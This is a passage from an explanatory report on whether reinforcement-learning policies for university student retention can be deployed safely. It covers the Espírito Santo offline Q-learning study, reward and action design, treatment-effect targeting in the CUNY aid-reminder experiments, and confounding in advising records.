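# Reinforcement-Learning Policies for Student Retention: Whether They Can Be Deployed Safely and What Evidence Is Needed

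## How a computer learns which students to help

Retention means that a student stays enrolled at a university from one term or year to the next. Universities measure it because many students never finish their degrees. EdTech Magazine's *AI Tools to Reduce College Dropout Rates* (2026) cites an Education Data Initiative figure that roughly three in ten American college students leave without earning any degree. To keep such students, universities offer advising calls, tutoring, grants and supervised study plans. They lack the staff and money to give every student all of these, so someone has to decide which student gets which help, and when.

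Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that could take over part of that decision. A program learns a policy from many records of situations, actions and results. The policy is a rule that takes the information held about a student and returns an action, such as an advising call, an aid grant or no contact. Researchers have trained such a policy on real university records, but training does not supply the further evidence needed to judge whether a university could use one safely.

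### Prediction and the advisor's choice

Most universities that apply machine learning to retention use it for prediction. Software computes a risk score, the predicted probability that a student will leave, from grades, enrolment history, activity on course websites and similar data. Some universities use the probability of staying instead. Florida International University, for instance, treats any student whose score falls below 70% as at risk, and staff then decide how to help. Georgia State University tracks more than 800 risk factors for every student daily, according to EdTech Magazine. When a student there drops a class in mid-semester, the system notifies an advisor, who contacts the student. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) describes a large university where a model updates each student's probability of completion every day. The support team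 uses that probability as one of its main inputs when deciding whom to contact.

In all these cases, people choose which help to give. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how they choose in *Discretion in the Loop*, which draws on the logs of an intensive advising programme at Georgia State for students who entered in 2016. Five advisors held 5,269 meetings over four years. After each meeting, they recorded what they had done from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a class schedule, sending the student to an instructor or suggesting career counselling. The advisors could see the software's risk rating, but they also heard about money troubles, family circumstances and career plans, which no administrative database held. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two in three of the interventions plausibly drew on such knowledge. Expert choices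 must pass their statistical test, but other choices might pass it too, so the figure is only suggestive. The finding matters for a computer that learns from such logs, because they record the advisor's choice but often omit the reason for it.

In the *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026), 72% of 130 American technology chiefs said their institution had an early-alert or student intervention system, and 54% said their institution used predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early. Only 26% reported using predictive analytics for personalised advising, and 17% said their institution did not use it for student success at all. The response rate was 6%, so these figures are approximate.

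EDUCAUSE (2024), an association for technology in higher education, separates predictive analytics, which forecasts events, from prescriptive analytics, which recommends actions. A learned policy is prescriptive. In a poll with 103 responses, no more than 13% of respondents reported prescriptive analytics in any one area of their institution's work. Flaherty (2026) reports in *The Priority?* that many institutions still struggle with the more basic task of collecting and using student data.

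Some colleges are trying to help students sooner after an alert. In autumn 2026, Austin Community College in Texas began rolling out a platform to about 46,000 students. *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026) reports that the college's chancellor wants students to be offered tutoring times as soon as they get a poor grade. This would speed up the response, but tutoring might still not be the right help for a particular student.

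### Why a risk score cannot choose the help

The value of helping a student depends on the treatment effect, the difference in the student's outcome with and without a given form of help. A risk score does not measure this. One student may be very likely to leave for reasons an advisor can't change, while another at moderate risk would stay if someone fixed a timetable problem.

Combrink, Marivate and Rosman (2022) illustrate this point with a simulation in *Reinforcement Learning in Education*. They imagined four kinds of student and assumed a chance of passing for each. The simulation involved no real students. The last column below is the difference between the two before it.

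| Kind of student | Chance of passing with the wrong help | Chance of passing with the right help | Gain from the right help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes regardless | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Borderline | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Fails unless helped correctly | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Often fails even with the right help | 0% | 50% | 50 points |

The students in the bottom two rows would have the same risk score, since both are certain to fail without the right help, but that help benefits one twice as much as the other. The borderline student has half their risk but gains as much as the student in the last row. A university that worked down a list from the highest score would therefore spend some of its advisors' time on students who would gain less from it than others would, and the list would not show which help each student needed.

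*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) similarly concludes, by mathematical argument, that the measurements that best predict an outcome are almost never the ones that best guide an intervention. *Lost in Translation* (2022), a study of machine learning in education, says that earlier work had largely taken the step from prediction to intervention for granted.

A policy specifies which help to offer which student, and it need not involve any learning. *CS-Guide* (2025), a monitoring system for computer science students, began with a table of rules written by hand. The table linked warning signs, such as a grade below B- just before the deadline for dropping a course, to responses such as tutoring or a time-management workshop. The rules soon conflicted. A student who was both isolated and overcommitted, for example, might have no time for the social events that the table prescribed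 for isolation. As such cases became more common, the developers turned to machine learning to predict the intervention.

Timing adds a further difficulty, because help given this term changes the student's situation and therefore what help makes sense next term. A grant may do little for a student who is failing every course but help the same student a good deal a year later. The simulation by Combrink and colleagues used bandit algorithms, which learn which option works best but treat each choice as separate. Full reinforcement learning deals with a sequence of choices, in which an early action may have its benefit only years later.

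### The Espírito Santo study

de Lima and Krohling (2021), in *Discovering an Aid Policy to Minimize Student Evasion Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied the full form to real students. "Evasion" is their word for dropout. They used records from their own institution, the Federal University of Espírito Santo in Brazil, covering 1,342 undergraduates who began and ended their studies between 2008 and 2018. The records contain 13,150 semesters, or nearly ten per student.

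Such a study first needs a state, the description of a student on which the policy bases its choice. The records held 37 features for each semester, including social and demographic ones, but de Lima and Krohling built the state from ten academic features. Three are the degree programme's total hours, suggested length and maximum length. Six are the averages and spreads of grades, course hours and attendance across the semester's courses. The tenth is the number of courses completed.

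A clustering algorithm then grouped semesters with similar values, and each group became a state. De Lima and Krohling tried two algorithms, X-means and OPTICS. Dropout rates varied gradually from one X-means group to another, which suggests that the groups captured something relevant. But the policy must treat all students in a group alike, so it cannot respond if one of them has just lost a job and the grades do not yet show it. De Lima and Krohling acknowledge that a student's real situation is only partly observable, but they treat the record as complete to keep the problem manageable.

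An action is what the university does for the student in a given semester. There were ten possible actions, made up of five options for student aid, each with or without a mandatory supervised study plan.

The reward is the number the algorithm is trained to maximise. Here it was 1 for a student's last semester if it ended in successful completion, and 0 for every other semester. Students who transferred elsewhere counted as dropouts. The reward included no penalty for giving aid, so the algorithm was not trained to limit it. Because only the last semester could earn a reward, the dataset's 13,150 semesters provide only 1,342 outcomes to learn from.

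Discounting makes a later reward worth slightly less than an earlier one. The study multiplied the reward by 0.99 for each semester of delay. Graduation eight semesters away is therefore worth 0.99 to the eighth power, or about 0.92, and graduation twelve semesters away about 0.89. The discounted reward was slightly higher for faster graduation and far higher for graduation than for dropout.

The logging policy is the way the university actually allocated aid and study plans in those years. At most universities this is some mixture of eligibility rules and staff judgement. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from these past records alone and cannot try a different action to see what would happen. In the more familiar online form, the program tries an action, observes the result and adjusts. The main reason for working offline is that trying actions on students could harm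 them before the program had learned anything useful. However, an offline program can find only the best policy the records can support, and better ones may exist.

### How the algorithm learns

The study used a form of Q-learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the discounted reward to expect if a student in state $s$ gets action $a$ this semester and the best available action in every semester after that. It starts from arbitrary values and corrects them with one logged semester after another. Each logged semester supplies a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the state $s'$ in which the student began the next semester. The correction is

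$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.99 in this study. In words: take the reward that arrived, add the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and compare the total with the old estimate. Then move the old estimate some of the way towards that total. The learning rate, $\alpha$, sets how far.

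Suppose the current estimate for giving a grant in some state is 0.60. A logged student in that state got the grant, earned no reward that semester, and moved to a state whose best action has an estimated value of 0.80. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80, or 0.792. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the gap, from 0.60 to about 0.62. A student's final semester has no next state, so the total is just the reward, 1 or 0. Over many passes through the records, the value of graduating spreads backwards from final semesters to the earlier ones that led there.

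de Lima and Krohling used a neural network to hold the estimates, in a variant known as a dueling double deep Q-network. One copy of the network picks the best next action, and a second copy, which changes more slowly, supplies that action's value. When training ends, the policy is easy to read off, since in each state it recommends the action with the highest estimate. Training took about 38 seconds per run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. Computing power is no obstacle to a university that wants such a policy.

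The weak point is the term that takes the maximum over all possible next actions, because some of those actions may hardly occur in the records for students in that state. Suppose a group of students graduates 60% of the time whatever the university does, and only three of them received a grant together with a study plan. There is about a one-in-five chance that all three graduate by luck alone. If they do, the algorithm will tend to rate the combination at nearly 1, choose it over everything else, and pass the inflated value back to earlier semesters. An online learner would find the mistake by trying the combination, but an offline learner has only the existing records. The defence is enough support, meaning that the logged data include similar students who received the actions the policy would choose.

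### What the study found

de Lima and Krohling could not try their policy on students, so they turned to off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a candidate policy would have performed from data that a different policy produced. They expressed the result as a multiple of the reward that the university's own practice had earned. A value of 1 means no change.

The estimated reward of the learned policies depended on the estimator. It was about 1.5 times the logged reward under sequential weighted doubly robust estimation (SWDR), but about 1.0 times under MAGIC, which blends SWDR with predictions from a model of students' progress. The choice of clustering method made little difference. Estimates can differ like this when the estimators rely to different degrees on a model and on a small number of heavily weighted students.

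With so little discounting, the reward is close to a count of graduates. If 50 in 100 students graduate under current practice, the two answers, multiples of 1.5 and 1.0, would mean 75 graduates and 50. The paper cites an OECD figure that about a third of students fail to complete their programmes. At a university with that record, a multiple of 1.5 would require practically every student to graduate, and it is hard to believe that any combination of grants and study plans could achieve that.

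The abstract of de Lima and Krohling's paper gives the result as "roughly 1.0 to 1.5 times" the logged reward. These figures are two estimates from the same records, so the true value need not lie between them, and the lower one means no improvement. In the body of the paper, de Lima and Krohling write that there is "no guarantee" that the policies are effective, because offline learning tends to overestimate policies that depart from past practice. They suggest algorithms that stay closer to past practice.

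Another reason for caution is that the policies relied almost entirely on two of the ten actions. De Lima and Krohling suggest that the other eight may do nothing to improve the reward, or may have been too rare in the records for the algorithm to learn how to use them properly. If the first explanation is right, a university might reasonably stop funding some kinds of aid, but if the second is right, doing so could take away help that works. The study's results do not show which is right, and an administrator who saw only the recommendations would not know that the question existed.

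### Work since 2021

Later research has still mostly used simulations. In the simulation by Combrink and colleagues, a bandit algorithm that explored 1% of the time earned about 80% of the possible reward for the two middle kinds of student. For the hardest kind, it averaged about 20%, compared with about 10% for random recommendations, and in several runs it fell to zero. These results show that the algorithm can recover pass rates the researchers had written into the program, but they provide no evidence about real advising.

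*Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in an AI-Based Student Intervention System* (2026), a Talk by Students article by H. Nguyen of Turku University of Applied Sciences in Finland, is the nearest successor to the Brazilian study. Nguyen trained a deep Q-network to choose among automated messages, personal contact from staff, and intensive support such as one-to-one tutoring. The reward included a penalty for neglecting disadvantaged students. After more than 32,000 simulated episodes, built on data from the Open University in Britain, the policy chose automated messages 76.5% of the time, personal contact 5.8% and intensive support 17.7%. Nguyen reports higher completion among vulnerable groups, but the students were simulated and were assumed to respond to events just as historical probabilities implied. Nguyen names that assumption as a main limitation and calls for field testing.

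*An Agent-Based Simulation of Regularity-Driven Student Attrition* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning as future work, followed by randomised trials. *Achieving optimal trade-off for student dropout prediction with multi-objective reinforcement learning* uses reinforcement learning to predict dropout, and Crosse, LeDuc and Trask, in *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, use it to choose among dropout predictors. Although these two papers sound similar in subject, neither system selects help for students.

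As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested a learned retention policy on enrolled students. The direct evidence from real records consists of the two offline estimates from Espírito Santo.

Reinforcement learning has got much further in tutoring software than in student retention. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) reports live tests of learned policies in more than 166,000 practice sessions, where the policies beat random assistance in all six courses. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another tutor tested on students, which helped mainly by keeping them practising for longer. Offline methods are also used in tutoring, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) cites one offline policy that did better than letting students choose their own exercise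 format. But the effect of a hint can be measured within minutes, and a poor hint does the student little harm. The first of the live tests took nine days, whereas a retention trial using the Espírito Santo reward would have to wait about five years for the typical student's result.

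## Defining the help, the goal and the comparison

Before de Lima and Krohling trained their policy at Espírito Santo, they had to decide which actions it could choose, what to reward, and what to compare the result with. Training cannot correct a poor decision on any of these. The policy cannot choose help that students need if that help is missing from its list of actions, and if the reward measures the wrong outcome, better training will only make the policy more effective at producing that outcome.

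### What the policy can offer

The list of actions should start from the reasons students leave. *Motor City Momentum*, a report by the research organisation MDRC, found that the reasons students most often gave for dropping out of community colleges in Detroit were non-academic, such as money. A policy limited to tutoring and study plans would have offered little help to students who left for these reasons.

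Each action also needs a definition that separates what the university offered from what the student received. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a logged "action" in a hospital may be an order that nobody carried out, and the same can happen at a college. The Detroit Promise Path added coaching and monthly payments to an existing scholarship, and MDRC's *The Detroit Promise Path Evaluation* reports that four of the five colleges ran it as designed. A record of "offered coaching" would therefore have meant something different at the fifth college.

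For most purposes the action should be the offer of help, because the university controls offers but students decide whether to accept. Suppose 40% of students accept an offer of tutoring, and tutoring raises their chance of graduating by 10 percentage points. The offer then raises the graduation rate among all students who receive it by 4 points, and a planner should use that figure. The university should still record what help each student received, so it can tell whether a weak result arose because tutoring does little or because few students turned up.

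Staff time limits how many offers a university can honour. The five Georgia State advisors described earlier held about 260 meetings each per year. If a policy considers students one at a time and pays nothing for staff time, it may recommend the most intensive help for all of them. The university's actual problem is to choose an action $a_i$ for each student $i$ so as to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i \tau_i(a_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c(a_i) \le B$$

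where $\tau_i(a_i)$ is the treatment effect of that action on that student, $c(a_i)$ is the staff time it takes, and $B$ is the staff time available.

A limit on staff time can change which kind of help is better. If a phone call takes half an hour and raises a student's chance of graduating by 2 percentage points, while a series of meetings takes four hours and raises it by 8, the meetings are better for any single student. But 100 hours of staff time is enough for 200 calls, which would produce four extra graduates, or 25 series of meetings, which would produce two. The limit also complicates a live trial, because meeting with one student may delay help for another.

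Some actions should not be available to the policy. The clearest case is withdrawing aid from a student who already receives it, because the student may have planned rent and working hours around the money and may be unable to undo the damage. Attaching a penalty to withdrawal may not prevent it. Zhao advises against relying on penalties alone for hard exclusions in medicine, because an algorithm can accept a penalty in exchange for a larger expected gain. If the penalty for withdrawing a grant is equivalent to 0.2 graduates, and the algorithm estimates that the money would add 0.3 graduates elsewhere, it will withdraw the grant, even though that estimate may be wrong.

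It is safer to delete the action of withdrawing support. The designer has to delete it in training as well as in use, since Q-learning would otherwise include the value of the forbidden action in its estimates for earlier semesters. A policy can also withdraw support without having an explicit action for it. The Espírito Santo policy chose among five aid options each semester, so a recommendation to switch options could end a student's existing support. A rule that current aid continues unless the student asks for a change would prevent this.

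### What counts as success

An algorithm rewarded for next-term enrolment will favour keeping students enrolled longer. The reward is still attractive because the result arrives within months and can be recorded for every student each term, whereas graduation takes years and happens once.

Suppose a policy earns 1 for every term in which a student is enrolled, with the discount factor of 0.99 used at Espírito Santo. Over $n$ terms the total is

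$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{\,n-1} = \frac{1 - 0.99^n}{0.01}$$

A student who graduates after eight terms is worth 7.7, and one who graduates after twelve is worth 11.4. A student who pays for ten terms and leaves without a degree is worth 9.6, more than the one who graduated on time. A graduation bonus worth about two terms of enrolment is enough to rank the eight-term graduate above the student who left, but the bonus would have to be worth more than 99 terms to rank the eight-term graduate above the twelve-term graduate.

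The choice of outcome also changes what a policy would recommend to a single student. For example, a first-year engineering student might be struggling with compulsory mathematics and would probably do better in a design programme at another college. The figures below are invented.

| Action | Enrolled here next term | Credits earned next year | Graduates here | Graduates anywhere | Average debt on leaving |
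|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest easier courses and postpone mathematics | 90% | 27 | 40% | 45% | $24,000 |
| Offer tutoring in mathematics now | 80% | 24 | 50% | 55% | $22,000 |
| Help the student transfer | 15% | 20 | 5% | 65% | $18,000 |

A policy rewarded for next-term enrolment would choose the easier courses. So would one rewarded for credits, because the credits need not count towards the degree the student wants. A policy rewarded for graduation at the same university would choose tutoring. Only a policy rewarded for graduation anywhere, or for low debt, would choose the transfer, which gives this student the best chance of a degree. Under the Espírito Santo reward, that transfer would have counted as a dropout, even if the student later graduated elsewhere.

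Graduation is a better target than enrolment, but a university can raise its graduation rate without teaching anyone more. In *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased*, Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) found that grade inflation explains most of the rise in American completion rates since the 1990s. The pattern held in national surveys and in the records of nine large public universities. At one public liberal arts college, grades rose even among students who performed equally well on identical exams. The researchers did not study course advice, but their result suggests that a policy could raise graduation by steering students towards lenient grading. They cautioned, as quoted in Inside Higher Ed, that grade inflation may do harm "if it changes what is learned in college."

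A retention rate can also rise because the university stops counting some students. In 2015 the president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland proposed identifying 20 to 25 freshmen at risk of dropping out and inviting them to leave early with a refund. A former teacher there told Marketplace (2016) that the president wanted this done before the university had to report its entering class to the federal government. The Christian Science Monitor's *Controversy over fired professors at Mount St. Mary's goes national* quotes the president's estimate: "This one thing will boost our retention 4-5 percent."

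The estimate is arithmetically plausible. Higher Ed Dive gives the university's freshman retention rate as 78%, which means 312 students return in a hypothetical class of 400. If 22 of the 88 who would have left are gone before the count, the rate rises to 312 out of 378, or 82.5%, though no additional student has stayed. Higher Ed Dive also reports that the university never used its planned survey to pick out students for removal. In findings reproduced by FIRE, a free-speech organisation, the trustees said the programme was meant to find and help struggling students earlier. Whatever the programme's purpose, an algorithm rewarded for the reported rate could raise it by getting students to leave before the count. The reward should therefore count every student who enrolled on the first day.

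The president defended the plan by saying that it would save families thousands of dollars in debt. A student who is certain to fail does save money by leaving early. But rewarding a policy only for low debt would favour sending away anyone whose success was in doubt, so it is better to report debt alongside graduation than to replace graduation with it. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) points out that whether a degree is worth its cost may depend on the person's interests, school grades and family background. Treating every departure as a loss assumes that the degree is worth its cost for every student.

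If a university uses an early outcome because graduation takes too long to measure, it needs evidence that improving the early outcome also improves graduation. The Detroit trial shows how uncertain that link can be. It gave 829 students the Promise Path as well as the scholarship, and 439 the scholarship alone. Early on, 32.9% of the Promise Path group enrolled full time, compared with 22.6% of the scholarship-only group, and almost twice as many completed 24 or more credits in their first year. An MDRC researcher called the effects on second-semester enrolment among the largest the organisation had seen in rigorous tests.

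After four years, students offered coaching had enrolled in an average of 3.2 semesters, compared with 2.9 for students not offered it. 11.1% of the coaching group had earned a credential, compared with 9.7% of the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about 2 percentage points worse with coaching to 5 points better. The programme may still raise the share of students who earn a credential, since about a fifth were still enrolled. But a policy trained on first-year enrolment would have looked like a large success before anyone knew whether more students would earn one.

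For most universities, the most defensible main reward is graduation from any institution within a fixed period, with debt and credits towards the chosen degree tracked separately. In the United States, the National Student Clearinghouse has enrolment and credential data that include other colleges, which MDRC used, but it holds no credit totals. The combined measure also mattered in Detroit, where just over 20% of the coached group and 17% of the comparison group had graduated or transferred to a four-year college.

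Any reward reflects a judgement about how much one outcome is worth relative to another. Zhao recommends retraining with different reward weights as a main part of the analysis. If a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, the university's goal is unclear, and it should clarify that goal before comparing algorithms.

### Whom to help when there is not enough for everyone

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, contrast ranking students by risk with ranking them by treatment effect. For students with characteristics $x$, the average treatment effect is

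$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

where $Y(1)$ is the outcome with help and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it. The best evidence on how the two rankings compare in higher education comes from two experiments at the City University of New York (CUNY), which Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed.

American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. CUNY and ideas42, an organisation that applies behavioural science, sent text messages and emails to community college students who had not renewed by February. The messages urged them to file by the priority deadline of 30 June and told them where to get help. A control group received only the college's usual emails. The 2017 experiment covered 25,167 students at three colleges and assigned half of them to the reminders. The 2018 experiment covered 40,638 students at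 five colleges, and 86% of them received reminders. These came in two versions, which the analysis pooled.

The reminders raised on-time filing by 6.4 percentage points in 2017, from 37% to 43%, and by 12.1 points in 2018, from 38% to 50%. The standard errors were 0.6 and 0.7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for either result.

Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university could have reminded only half the students. They could answer this from the existing data because reminders had been assigned at random, so any group that a rule would pick included some students who had received reminders and comparable ones who had not. They fitted each rule on nine-tenths of the students and tested it on the remaining tenth, in rotation, so that no rule was tested on students whose results had helped to design it. Some filing rates below are approximate.

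| Who gets reminders | On-time filing | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to file | 38.5% | Less than a third |
| A random half | 40% | 50% |
| The half with the largest effects, as estimated by a causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half chosen by a simpler model | 42% | 75% |
| Everybody | 43% | 100% |

Sending reminders to the students at greatest risk of not filing worked less well than choosing students at random. Giving priority to those most likely to file, the reverse of the usual practice, did well. Athey and colleagues suggest that a reminder works on people who are already close to filing and does little for those with a more serious obstacle.

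The causal forest is a machine-learning method that splits students into many small groups and compares reminded and unreminded students within each. It found real differences between students, but its estimates were noisy even with 25,000 students. The simpler model, which did better, predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder and assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same amount. Under that assumption, a reminder helps most for students with about a 50% chance of filing without one. If it multiplies the odds by 1.35, it lifts a student from 50% to 57%, but lifts one at 5% only to about 7% and one at 95% only to 96%. The 95% confidence interval for the model's share of the benefit ran from 67% to 84%.

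The result does not show how to ration other kinds of help. The analysis measured whether students filed a form on time, not whether they stayed enrolled. Athey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which text messages about aid renewal raised retention into the second year, so filing and retention may be connected, but the students who respond well to reminders may not be the ones who would stay enrolled because of them. An advisor who meets a student every week can also deal with obstacles that a text message can't, and the students at greatest risk might then gain the most. The experiments do establish that a university can lose much of the value of its help by assuming that the students at greatest risk will benefit most.

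There is a moral case for helping the students at greatest risk first, even if the average benefit is smaller. Raji and colleagues describe protecting the worst-off as an important social value and ask organisations to debate the trade-off openly. At CUNY, reminders raised filing by about 4 percentage points among students whom the risk ranking placed in the lower half of predicted filing rates, and by about 9 or 10 points among those in the upper half. To justify reminding the lower half first, a university would have to value an on-time application from one of those students more than twice as much as one from the upper half. It could reasonably do so, but it might also look for stronger help for students who don't respond to reminders.

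### What to compare the policy with

How good a policy looks depends on what it is compared with. Choosing students with the causal forest did 2.7 points better than choosing them by risk ranking and a little over 1 point better than choosing them at random. It did slightly worse than using the simpler model and about 2 points worse than reminding everybody. A vendor's report of only the first comparison would be accurate but would omit most of what the university needed to know.

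To find out whether a policy would help its students, a university should compare it with current practice. The comparison should include everything that would change, such as how advisors see recommendations and whether they follow them. The university should also compare the policy with a simple rule to find out whether the learning adds anything. If the policy raises the graduation rate by 3 percentage points over current practice, and calling every student who fails a first-term course also raises it by 3, the university should use the calling rule.

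Simple rules for choosing which pupils to help can work as well as individual predictions. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied a state system that uses more than 40 features to predict whether each pupil will finish high school on time. The predictions were good. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those labelled high-risk. Yet Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing pupils by school and district characteristics, such as size, budget and average income, would have produced at least as many extra graduates as choosing them by individual predictions. Dropouts were concentrated in certain schools, with five accounting for 10% of the state's total.

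The argument made by Perdomo and colleagues depends on help working equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. The CUNY reminders did not work that way, and the researchers warn against applying their Wisconsin finding to places unlike Wisconsin. The lesson for a university is to test the equivalent rule, perhaps extra help for everyone in the degree programmes with the highest dropout rates, before paying for individual predictions.

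Comparing a policy with a lottery among eligible students shows whether its choices are better than chance. The CUNY risk ranking did no better than chance. Comparing the policy with helping everyone shows whether it is necessary to choose. Athey and colleagues found no sign that reminders discouraged anyone from filing, and reminders are cheap, so they concede that targeting had limited value in this case. For every 1,000 students, reminding all of them would produce about 64 extra on-time applications. Reminding only the best-chosen half would produce about 48 and save 500 sets of text messages.

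Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studies the general question of when better predictions improve outcomes more than wider access does. At CUNY, helping the best-chosen half of students instead of a random half would have added a quarter of the full benefit, while expanding from a random half to everyone would have added half of it. The balance would be different for coaching, where doubling the number of students could mean doubling the staff.

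Supporters of a learned policy can reply that current practice is a poor standard. Few universities have tested how their advisors choose students, and those choices may treat students unequally. Wisconsin's system had run for years before Perdomo and colleagues evaluated it. They compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label and estimated that the label raised on-time graduation by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from -2% to 12%, so it may have had no effect. They also found that the system could give White pupils priority over non-White pupils at equal risk. On this view, a university that rejects a learned policy is choosing to keep its old one, with no better evidence for it.

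The argument is right that current practice should face the same tests as a reinforcement-learning policy. This justifies checking current practice for unequal treatment, and it gives a university a reason to run a trial when it might otherwise do nothing. It also weakens the objection that a trial would deprive some students of help known to work, since often nobody knows whether the help works.

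The argument that current advising is also untested does not show that the new policy is better. A university may not know how much its advising adds compared with no advising, but it does know how many students graduate under it. If half of the 1,342 students at Espírito Santo had graduated, the sampling error on that rate would be less than 3 percentage points either way, while the two offline estimates for the learned policy would be 25 points apart. The university would be replacing a policy whose graduation rate it had measured with one whose rate it had not, and not knowing how much advising contributed to the old rate would not make the new one any more certain.

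A university can also fix an unfair practice without waiting for a learned policy to replace it. If it finds that its risk list unfairly passes over some students, it can correct the list or draw lots among eligible students next term. But a policy trained on that university's past records would learn from the unfair choices.

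## Checking whether past records can show what helped

Besides reflecting unfair choices, past records can mislead a learning algorithm by leaving out things that students told advisors and that advisors acted on. This can produce confounding, the distortion that arises when something influences both who received help and how they fared. Confounding can make help that works look harmful.

### How useful coaching can look harmful

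In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students with the same recorded grades, credits and degree programme, 200 are in a crisis, such as an eviction or a parent's illness, that only their advisors know about. Without coaching, 40% of the students in crisis would stay enrolled, as would 80% of the rest. Coaching raises both rates by 10 percentage points. The advisors sensibly focus on the students in crisis, coaching 150 of those 200 and 100 of the other 800.

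| | Coached | Of whom stayed | Not coached | Of whom stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 150 | 75 (50%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Not in crisis | 100 | 90 (90%) | 700 | 560 (80%) |
| All students | 250 | 165 (66%) | 750 | 580 (77.3%) |

Coached students do 10 points better in each of the first two rows. But the database contains only the last row, where they do 11.3 points worse because 60% of them were in crisis, compared with 7% of the other students.

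An algorithm that learned from these records would value coaching at 0.66 and no contact at 0.773, so it would coach nobody. An offline estimate from the same records would predict 77.3% retention under that policy, up from 74.5% under the advisors. Retention would actually fall to 72%, a loss of 25 students in every 1,000.

More data would not correct the mistake, because with a million such students the estimate would still be about -11.3 points, only with less uncertainty. A conservative algorithm would not correct it either. Such algorithms avoid actions that are rare in the logged data, but a quarter of these students received coaching. As Zhao notes, conservative methods reduce extrapolation but cannot estimate a causal effect that can't be identified from the records.

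Confounding can also make useless help look effective. If advisors recommend a schedule to any student who asks for one, and students ask because they already plan to return, the recommendation will appear to improve retention even if it does nothing. A university therefore can't assume that its estimates understate the benefit of help.

### What advisors at Georgia State knew

The best evidence of how often advisors use such knowledge comes from the Georgia State logs that Schechtman and colleagues analysed. The logs come from a randomised trial with 1,037 students, in which 520 got the intensive advising programme and 517 got standard advising. Random assignment made it possible to measure the programme's overall effect, which included a higher graduation rate. But advisors chose freely among the 20 interventions, so the trial did not randomise the choice that a learned policy would have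 to make.

To test those choices, the researchers paired students whose administrative data nearly matched and repeatedly swapped interventions within pairs at random. If the advisors' real choices predicted outcomes better than the swapped ones, either the choices reflected information missing from the data or the interventions had changed the outcomes. Five of the 20 types of intervention passed this test for term grades or for persistence, defined as enrolment in the next term. These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the cleaned data, the basis for the earlier two-in-three estimate.

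Three of the five interventions predicted worse outcomes: telling a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule, and warning about progress towards the degree. A learning algorithm could easily classify these as harmful, but the advisors' notes suggest that they were responding to students' problems. Of the 166 reasons they noted for telling a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, such as missed meetings. A fourth intervention, recommending a schedule, predicted persistence, but according to the notes, students often asked for that advice themselves.

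The two-in-three figure may overstate how much information would always be unavailable to an algorithm. The matching used students' characteristics at entry and the current semester, whereas a real system would also have recent grades. The tests on grades also compared interventions with grades from the same term, so some warnings may have followed a failed midterm exam that a database could have recorded. Missed meetings are also easy to log. Other facts in the notes are harder to capture, such as a health condition that kept one student from walking far between classrooms. The Espírito Santo policy could not have accounted for this condition because its state features were purely academic.

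Schechtman and colleagues also prove that observational records alone cannot show whether an intervention was expertly targeted. They define an intervention as expertly targeted if it improves the student's outcome, the advisor chose it because of information outside the data, and that information identifies a student who benefits more from it. They construct two causal models, one where the definition holds and one where it fails, and adjust the random variation so that both generate exactly the same records. No statistical test on those records can therefore tell the models apart.

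The coaching example works the same way. Each row below is a different account of what happened, but all of them produce the same records, in which 165 of 250 coached students and 580 of the 750 others stayed. The first two rows have the same hidden group of 200 and the same pattern of coaching.

| What might be true | Retention in crisis, without and with coaching | Retention of the rest, without and with coaching | Effect of coaching |
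|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching helps | 40%, 50% | 80%, 90% | +10 points |
| Coaching does nothing | 57.5%, 57.5% | 78.75%, 78.75% | 0 |
| Coaching harms, and there is no hidden crisis | None in crisis | 77.3%, 66% | -11.3 points |

The coaching in this example helps both groups equally, so it would not count as expertly targeted. Confounding still arises if advisors act on something that also affects whether students stay, even if the advisors are not experts.

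### Three conditions for a causal reading

Logged data can show what helped students over several terms only if three conditions hold. No unrecorded factor can have influenced both the actions taken and the students' outcomes. The data must include enough cases in which the actions in question were taken with comparable students. Every variable must also have the correct date.

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, state the condition about hidden causes formally, under the name sequential ignorability. In simplified form it is

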